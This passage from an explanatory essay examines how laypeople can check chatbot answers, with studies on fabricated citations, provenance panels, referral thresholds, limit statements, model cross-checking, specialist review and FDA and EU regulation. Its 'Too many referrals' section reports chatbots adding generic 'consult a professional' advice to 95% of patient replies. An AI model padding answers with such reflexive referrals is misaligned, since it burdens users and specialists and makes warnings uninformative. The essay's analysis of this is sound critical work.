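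The links also have to work. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that only 1% to 2% of citations were made up when chatbots searched the web. In a test that included long research reports, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 3% to 13% of links were made up and 5% to 18% did not open, depending on the model. Having more links was not a sign of quality, since GPT-5.1 gave about 46 per question and 8.5% of them failed to open, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 11 and 4.2% failed.

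A broken link gives the reader a reason to doubt the claim. A real source that does not support the claim is harder to catch, as in the report that Joe Riley sent to his oncologist. Opening the source helps only readers who can recognize the mismatch.

### Showing the steps behind a figure

A link to the data isn't enough to check a figure that the chatbot has calculated, because the error may be in the calculation. The reader needs the figure's provenance, a record of the data and steps that produced it. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot for analysing visits to an online shop. If it writes that 31.3% of South African mobile users abandoned their carts, the reader can hover over the number to open a panel. The panel shows that the software selected mobile visits from South Africa, and that 67.3% of these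 added an item to the cart and 36% went on to the checkout.

In two experiments with 90 people each, participants rated ten claims about the shop from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). One group saw only the claims, one also saw the computer code behind them, and one saw the linked steps. In the second experiment, four of the ten claims were wrong:

| Participants saw | Rating of correct claims | Rating of wrong claims |
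|---|---|---|
| Claims only | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Claims and code | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Claims and linked steps | 2.79 | −2.17 |

The linked steps improved judgement of both right and wrong claims, far more than any confidence label did. But that version also highlighted the wrong claims in red, along with the step that contradicted them, so it shows how people respond when software has already found the error. One wrong claim was that email brought in 45% of the visits from people aged 45 to 70, when the calculation had covered all ages. A careful reader could have noticed that the steps did not include an age filter, but the experiment does not show how many would have done so without the red highlighting.

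The first experiment gives some reason to be cautious about unhighlighted steps. All of its claims were correct, and the code raised people's ratings almost as much as the linked steps did. Yet 17 of the 30 people who saw the code had little or no programming experience, and some of them may have believed the claims just because an explanation was there, without following it.

It is unclear whether beginners benefited, because Law and colleagues give no separate results for them. Across the two experiments, 50 of the 180 participants described themselves as beginners in data analysis, but they worked in jobs related to it, so they probably knew more than a tenant or patient would. Participants gave opinions about accuracy and did not have to act on any claim.

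Other designs of this kind have not been tested with laypeople. *SpheriCity* (Qayyum, Werner and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that links its answers to individual pages of 36 reports on waste and recycling in cities. Six sustainability experts evaluated it by rating answers prepared in advance. Laypeople, unlike experts, may be unable to tell whether a cited page supports a claim.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

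Another approach is to have people answer the question themselves before they see the chatbot's answer. Bo and colleagues did this with all their participants, because they thought showing the advice with the question could make reliance artificially high. Because everyone answered first, their experiment can't show how much this helped.

In a test of a related design, the model gave guidance without stating its answer. People became better at keeping to their own judgement when it was better than the model's, on both the logic questions and the jars, but took significantly longer. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research in which interrupting people's quick judgements reduced overreliance, even among those who dislike analytical thinking.

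Deciding on an answer before asking the chatbot might also keep people willing to say "I don't know". In experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people almost stopped saying it once they could ask a model. Someone who has already written "I don't know" may examine a confident reply more closely. But a layperson who guesses instead may become attached to the guess, and surer of it if the chatbot agrees, as participants did in the study by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues.

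### When a model should refer

If a model can't make a doubtful answer safe with a signal, it can decline to answer and refer the person to a specialist. Whether it should do so depends on what a mistake would cost. Let q be the chance that the answer is wrong, C the cost of acting on a wrong answer and R the cost of a referral, including the fee, the time and the delay. Answering has an expected cost of q × C, so the model should refer when:

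q × C > R, or equivalently q > R ÷ C

Suppose the harm from acting on a wrong dose is 100 units and the inconvenience of calling a pharmacist is 5. The model should answer only when it is more than 95% confident, and otherwise refer the user to a pharmacist, because a chance of error above 5% makes the expected harm greater than the inconvenience of the call. A 19-point penalty for wrong answers in the scoring rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues gives the same threshold.

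The threshold changes with the person and the question. For someone with no doctor, a referral might mean a loss of 40 units, and the model should then answer whenever its confidence is above 60%. This puts a number on the argument that a chatbot is "better than nothing". If a mistake would mean a smaller loss than a referral, as with a question about what ferritin is, the model should always answer. The simple rule assumes that the specialist is always right. If the specialist is wrong 2% of the time, the expected loss from a referral is 5 + 2 = 7 units, and the threshold for the dose question falls to 93%.

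The rule works only if the model can identify its doubtful answers. Suppose people ask it 100 questions about doses, 80 easy and 20 hard. It has a 99% chance of being right on each easy question and a 60% chance on each hard one.

| What the model does | Cost of errors | Cost of referrals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 880 | 0 | 880 |
| Refers everything | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Answers the easy questions and refers the hard ones | 80 | 100 | 180 |

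If the model is overconfident and assigns 97% confidence to the hard questions, they all pass the 95% threshold. The model then answers every question at a total cost of 880, so the rule prevents no errors and people would be better off with a model that never answered. A model that assigned its average accuracy of about 91% as its confidence on every question would be well calibrated, but it would refer all 100 questions.

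Real models make this mistake. In Sánchez's test, GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on the document questions, but about 82% of its answers were right. At that accuracy, the average loss in this example would be 18 units per answer, compared with 5 per referral. In the puzzle task, the confidence that Poelitz and colleagues calculated from a model's raw probabilities averaged 97%, but only 53% of its placements were right. A developer could replace the stated confidence with the accuracy measured on similar questions, but that requires many checked answers, and few exist for rare emergencies.

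### Too many referrals

Too much caution also has drawbacks. In the example, referring the 80 easy questions as well would cost 400 units and prevent only 80 units of harm. Patients would pay more in fees and wait longer, and pharmacists would have less time for the questions that needed them.

Referrals also become uninformative when almost every reply includes one. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) analysed 35,055 replies from 41 models to questions about mental health cases. When the question came from a patient or caregiver, 95% of the replies recommended seeing a professional. Suppose that 10 of every 100 people who ask need prompt care, and that all 10 are among the 95 who get this advice. Then 10.5% of the people who get the advice need prompt care, barely more than the 10% of everyone who asks.

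The models answered the questions, and many of the cases may well have called for a professional. Advice to consult one may also protect some people who would otherwise have stayed at home. But only 66% of replies included this advice when the same cases came from a clinician, so it depended partly on who was asking. Patients who read "consult a healthcare professional" at the end of every reply can't tell when it matters. A specific warning, such as "Phone your doctor today, because this reading can affect the heart", gives them a deadline and a reason.

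### What a useful limit statement contains

The model can also answer and state the answer's limits, which falls between a plain answer and a referral. The results for warnings and hedges suggest that it should say what it did not check, what would change the answer and who can settle the question. For the café owner, it might write: "This rate covers the whole county, and I didn't check for a figure for your town. If most of your applicants live nearby, the local rate could be quite different. The statistical office can tell you whether it publishes one."

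A patient with raised ferritin could be shown a warning specific to that result, unlike "AI can make mistakes", which could appear under any answer. The warning might read, "I haven't seen your earlier results. A recent infection could explain a reading like this, but a steady rise over several tests would need investigating. Your doctor can compare your results and repeat the test."

The first part has some experimental support. In the puzzle task, precise descriptions of what the system had done helped people notice when it was not what they had asked for. Models rarely provide this information unprompted. In *Wrong with Confidence*, they answered 471 questions that left out something necessary, such as what the question referred to, and only 27 of those answers (5.7%) stated an assumption or mentioned the gap. To write such a statement, a model first has to detect that something is missing,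 and it can use the same detection to decide when to ask a clarifying question.

The second part, what would change the answer, has been tested the least. Many replies in the study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues included it, but no patient had to use those replies.

Evidence for the third part comes mainly from other kinds of warning. Zhou and colleagues cite an analysis of 127 papers on messages that use fear, such as health warnings, which found that these messages were more effective when they also told people how to respond. This fits the comments in their own experiment, where people knew they should be careful but not what to do. Zhou and colleagues suggest that chat interfaces should explain why a question is difficult for the model and when to go to a professional, but they have not tested this.

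*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of a combined statement. Its software marks doubtful passages in a long answer, explains why each may be unreliable and suggests what to do about it. Eighteen participants used both this software and a version that showed only confidence cues. With the fuller version, they checked more efficiently, focused on more suitable passages and found the task less demanding. However, they were verifying a text, which is different from deciding whether to worry about a blood test. None of these studies gave laypeople all three parts with an answer about their own data and then measured whether they relied on the right answers.

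A statement of limits could also make readers more confident in an answer. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations raised readers' confidence, so three careful sentences at the end of a five-paragraph reply might only make it seem more thorough. Readers who skim may not reach them. Putting the statement next to the figure it concerns and shortening the rest of the reply would reduce both risks.

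## Who can check the answers instead

Even a well-placed statement of limits leaves the reader to find someone who can settle the question. Other checks could happen before or soon after the answer reaches the reader. The model could review its own answer, or a second model could. The organisation that owns the data could test the chatbot, specialists could read some of the conversations, and a regulator could set conditions for the whole product.

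### A model checking its own answer

The cheapest check is for the developer to pay for a second run of the same model and have it abstain if the two answers disagree. In the test by Kalai and colleagues, this removed most of GPT-5's wrong answers but few of its right ones.

But those questions were hard. The check is much weaker when a model is usually right, because it tends to repeat the few errors it still makes, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in Humanity's First Exam.

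Giving the model something to check its answers against helps, but checking can also introduce errors. In SimulRAG, for example, the model misread correct simulator output while rewriting its claims.

### A second model

A second model can catch mistakes that only the first makes, but not those that both make. In the Dutch statistics test, the four models chose wrong categories on largely the same questions, so replacing one model's request with another's could have corrected only a small share of the errors.

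Two language models made the same mistake in ClimSight, a research system that answers questions about the climate of a particular place. In *Transforming climate services with LLMs and multi-source data integration*, Kuznetsov, Jost and colleagues asked ClimSight about the risks and benefits of climate change for growing wheat near Marrakech. GPT-4o wrote one answer, and o1-preview, a stronger model at the time, wrote another from nearly the same data. Both compared August temperatures of about 35°C with the 15°C to 23°C that suits wheat, and warned of heat stress.

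Farmers near Marrakech sow wheat in autumn and normally harvest it by early summer, so August is the wrong month to look at. Spring heat can still damage the crop, so the conclusion may well be right, but the figures do not support it. An agronomist would probably notice this at once, but someone who compared the two answers would find that they agree.

Kuznetsov and colleagues evaluated ClimSight on only 30 test questions, and a language model did all the scoring. They acknowledge that the evaluation lacks validation by outside experts, and plan to add expert reviews and user studies. Scores also depend on which model gives them. When two models labelled the same wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam, they disagreed on how many contained a warning.

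A second model can check every answer, which is its main advantage. Writing the Marrakech answer with GPT-4o took 41 seconds and cost about 8 cents. Using o1-preview for the final step raised this to 74 seconds and 39 cents. A check at that price is affordable for a question about a farm, and no specialist could read the same data in half a minute.

### The Met Office's chatbot

An organisation that owns the data knows what its figures mean and what else its archive contains. The Met Office, Britain's national weather service, produces the UK Climate Projections, which run to 2100. The data portal has more than 11,000 registered users, and a helpdesk of experts answers their questions. There are too few experts for so many users, so the Met Office and the University of Exeter developed a chatbot to handle typical queries (Biswas, Chahout and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented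 Generation to Communicate UK Climate Change Information*).

The software searches 85 reports, fact sheets and guides for relevant passages, and GPT-3.5 writes an answer from those passages alone. If they do not contain the answer, the model is instructed to ask the user once for more information and then suggest the helpdesk. This rule is simpler than weighing the chance of an error against the harm it could do, because it is the same whether the user needs the answer for a student essay or a new flood wall.

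Biswas and colleagues built 14 versions, which differed in how the software divided and searched the documents, ranked the passages and reworded the question. They compared them using automatic scores. One score measured how closely the answers stuck to the passages, and ranged from 0.81 to 0.93 out of 1. But GPT-3.5 assigned this score, so it was partly evaluating its own output. Another score counted how many of the names, keywords and numbers in the passages reappeared in the answer. An answer that swapped the figures for high and low emissions would get the same score as a correct one.

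After that, climate experts on the research team compared four versions and kept two. Ten Met Office staff then rated both versions' answers to four real helpdesk questions, with the helpdesk's own replies alongside. Each also spent up to 30 minutes using their preferred version to look for information on how to keep 30 new coastal military buildings cool in a warmer climate.

The ratings were mostly positive, but the comments showed that the chatbot handled broad questions better than specific ones. One rater complained that it had "just a headline message" instead of the underlying data. Some raters noticed that it left out information they knew existed. A layperson doesn't know what information exists and so can't notice these omissions, just as the lawyers in Blair and Maron's study could not see which documents the searches had missed.

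### What the staff ratings could not show

The raters judged whether answers were relevant, understandable, specific, comprehensive and authoritative. No rating directly measured correctness, although the experts who chose the two versions had considered it. The researchers had picked the four questions partly because they were easy to review without much background knowledge. Ten people and four questions are too few to estimate an error rate, and rare errors would probably not have come up.

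The main problem with a panel of experts is that experts are unusual users, and a larger panel would not solve it. They know that a projection depends on an emissions path, and they are unlikely to read a 30-year average as a forecast for one summer. If doctors in the Oxford trial had rated only the models' answers to the full scenarios, they would have approved most of them and missed how much worse people did when they used the same models.

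To find out how head teachers use the chatbot, the Met Office would have to watch them use it and check what they conclude. Biswas and colleagues plan to test the chatbot with a wider range of users. In 2025 it was still a prototype under internal evaluation, and the public could not use it.

A data owner's check also covers only its own chatbot, so it does not help someone who asks ChatGPT about British rainfall. Similarly, StatGPT's exact figures help only the people who use StatGPT. The check applies only to the version tested, so the Met Office would have to repeat much of it after replacing GPT-3.5. The British government funded the projections, so taxpayers would probably pay for the testing too, and the helpdesk would save some time in return.

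### Specialists who read some of the conversations

A specialist can read a random sample of conversations or only those that software flags as risky. Suppose 50 of 1,000 conversations contain a serious error. The software flags 60% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, for a total of 30 + 95 = 125. The specialist catches 90% of the errors she reads and reviews four conversations an hour, about as fast as ARUP's genetic counsellors reviewed test orders.

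| What the specialist reads | Conversations | Errors caught, out of 50 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 45 | 250 |
| Flagged conversations | 125 | 27 | 31 |
| A random sample of the same size | 125 | about 6 | 31 |

Flagging makes much better use of the specialist's time, but she never sees the 20 errors the software missed. These are likely to look the most ordinary, such as the sore calf that might be a blood clot. The software also can't flag what the user never mentions.

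The 90% may be too high. If the specialist did no better than the most experienced radiologists did with wrong suggestions in the mammogram study (45.5%), she would catch about 14 errors in the flagged conversations instead of 27. She might catch more by reading the patient's messages and forming a view before looking at the chatbot's reply.

A random sample catches few errors directly, but it can reveal what the flags miss. Its weakness is rare errors. If the true rate of dangerous replies is 1%, the chance of finding none in 300 randomly chosen conversations is:

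0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If specialists find no errors in a sample of 300 conversations, that is good evidence that the error rate is below about 1%, but not that it is below one in 1,000. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, they would have to read about 30,000 conversations without finding an error, which would take 7,500 hours at four an hour.

Small samples leave much doubt about how often even common errors occur. The doctor who reviewed replies for Fraile Navarro and colleagues rated 20 of 23 as safe. If those 23 were a random sample, the true share of unsafe replies could plausibly be from 3% to 34%.

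The closest real counts come from pharmacists who rechecked software-approved prescriptions and judged 1% or fewer improper. Doctors wrote those prescriptions, so a layperson's conversation with a chatbot probably contains more errors. The specialist reading it also has no standard form to compare it with.

Staffing limits specialist review more than accuracy does. If each of the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT health questions in a week had one conversation, and software flagged a tenth of those conversations, specialists would have 30 million to read every week. At four an hour, that would take about 190,000 specialists working 40 hours a week. A company could make the task manageable by flagging only possible emergencies, but it would then miss more of the other errors.

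A specialist who reviews a conversation the next morning can help improve the product, but the review comes too late to prevent a user from taking the wrong dose the night before. For specialists to take over while the user is still there, the company needs to have them on call day and night, and users need to know that a stranger may read their messages. The company pays for this at first, and users may later pay through subscriptions.

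### American rules for professionals and patients

A regulator reviews products rather than individual answers. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that helps to diagnose or treat disease. The Cures Act exempts some software for health professionals from device regulation. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the exemption.

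Software must meet four conditions to qualify. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as a laboratory result or a clinical guideline. It must support a professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement. It must let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

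The exemption covers only software for professionals, and FDA considers software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers to be a device. A program that lists possible causes of high ferritin, with the guidelines behind the list, could therefore qualify for this exemption if it is for doctors, but not if it is for patients such as Weinstock. This restriction fits the evidence that untrained readers catch few errors in meaning. In one example in the guidance, FDA (2026) treats software that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose as a device, both because no professional uses it and because the decision is urgent.

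The urgency condition is based on concern about automation bias. FDA considers people more likely to rely on a machine when they have to act quickly, so it does not exempt software for time-critical decisions, even if the user is a doctor. For slower decisions, the exemption is based on the assumption that a professional who can review the reasoning will do so. But the radiologists in the mammogram study often followed the wrong suggestion even though they had the images in front of them.

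American law is stricter on paper about software for patients, but in practice much depends on what a company intends its product for. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's health features are not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Such a statement may not settle the matter, because the FDA can also consider how a company designs and advertises a product. The agency also chooses not to enforce the device rules for some lower-risk software. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI (AI that produces text or images) "in a regulated way", even as consumer tools spread.

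### What the FDA has left open

In August 2026, FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate these systems. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, does not change any rules. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the FDA paper's central idea as judging risk on two scales. The first runs from software that only informs people to software that acts by itself, and the second is how much harm a wrong output could do.

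On these scales, explaining what ferritin is would carry little risk, while telling a patient with diabetes how much insulin to inject would carry a lot. A general chatbot does both in the same window, so a single assessment of the whole product could be too strict for the explanation and too lenient for the insulin dose.

The risk scales also do not determine which products count as devices. Covington notes that the FDA acknowledges some generative AI used in healthcare may fall outside its oversight, but that the agency does not explain which features would decide this. Whether a health chatbot counts as a device matters more to the company selling it than the details of the scales.

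For products that are medical devices, the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Monitoring could catch errors that appear only with real users, which the Met Office's ratings could not. The first patients to use a product would then be helping to find its faults. The agency would hold the maker of the finished device responsible for evaluating it, even if another company supplies the underlying model. It has asked how device makers should detect and respond to that supplier's updates to the model.

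The FDA received hundreds of comments on generative AI medical devices from patients, healthcare providers and device companies before comments closed on 19 October (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the devices' safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. This argument is persuasive for faults in the model, which a family doctor has no way to test, but weaker when the doctor had the patient's history and the chatbot did not.

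The FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). A settled policy may take longer. Covington notes that the agency published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and issued the key guidance only years later. Companies would pay for the required tests and probably pass some of the cost on to patients. The FDA's guidance would not cover a chatbot's answers about unemployment or flood risk, which are outside the agency's remit.

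### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classifies software mainly by its intended purpose. It treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment under the EU's device rules, or if it is meant to triage patients in emergency healthcare. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and design the systems so that people can oversee them. A general chatbot that its maker does not intend for medical use can fall outside these categories, though the maker must still let people know that they are dealing with AI.

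Climate tools fit this scheme poorly. Larosa, Calmanti and colleagues (2026), in *Perils and opportunities of AI for public climate services*, describe them as "ambiguously categorised" under the Act. A town may use a climate chatbot to decide how high to build a flood wall, while pupils use the same chatbot for homework. Larosa and colleagues also argue that the Act relies too heavily on companies' self-assessment to guarantee democratic oversight.

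A separate EU directive on product liability, also from 2024, determines when a maker must compensate someone for a defective product. It counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient injured by a chatbot's wrong reading would generally have to show that the software was defective and that the defect caused the injury, though courts can ease this burden in technically complex cases.

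The patient may still lose, because the directive does not treat information in itself as a product. In 2021, under the older rules, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could argue that its answer is information too, and the patient could reply that the software that produced the answer was at fault. No court can have ruled on this under the new directive yet.

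The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. If the café owner signs a lease because a chatbot gave her the wrong unemployment rate, she would need another legal basis for a claim, such as a contract, and the company's terms of use may limit that claim.

### Who answers for a wrong climate projection

A public body may produce the climate projections behind an answer, while one company supplies the language model, another hosts it, and a consultancy runs the chat window. If the answer leads a school to install the wrong cooling system, each can blame the others. Larosa and colleagues argue that this division makes it hard for users to tell who is legally responsible, and that the owner of the chat window decides how to present uncertainty and what redress users have.

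They scored 72 risks and opportunities of using AI in public climate services on a scale from 1 to 4, with risks counted as negative. Unresolved liability for AI errors averaged −3.00. A score of −3 means potential damage to existing services that would take a long time and a lot of money to repair. Among the economic risks for services close to the end user, only dependence on privately owned models scored worse (−3.25).

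These scores are the judgements of the paper's four authors, who gave identical scores on only four of the 72 items, not including liability. Their overall agreement was 0.25, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers usually want at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions. The averages are more reliable than any one author's scores, but the −3.00 is still an informed opinion, not a measurement. The argument about divided responsibility doesn't depend on that score.

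Larosa and colleagues suggest that comparing several models could make answers more robust, but they also call for human scrutiny and regular evaluation of the systems' output. In the Marrakech answers, two models agreed on the wrong month, which supports their call for human scrutiny. They also propose clearer quality checks and public schemes to share the risk, which would make it easier to tell who pays for an error. Under such a scheme, a town that built its flood wall too low might get compensation without first proving which company was at fault, and taxpayers would bear part of the cost.
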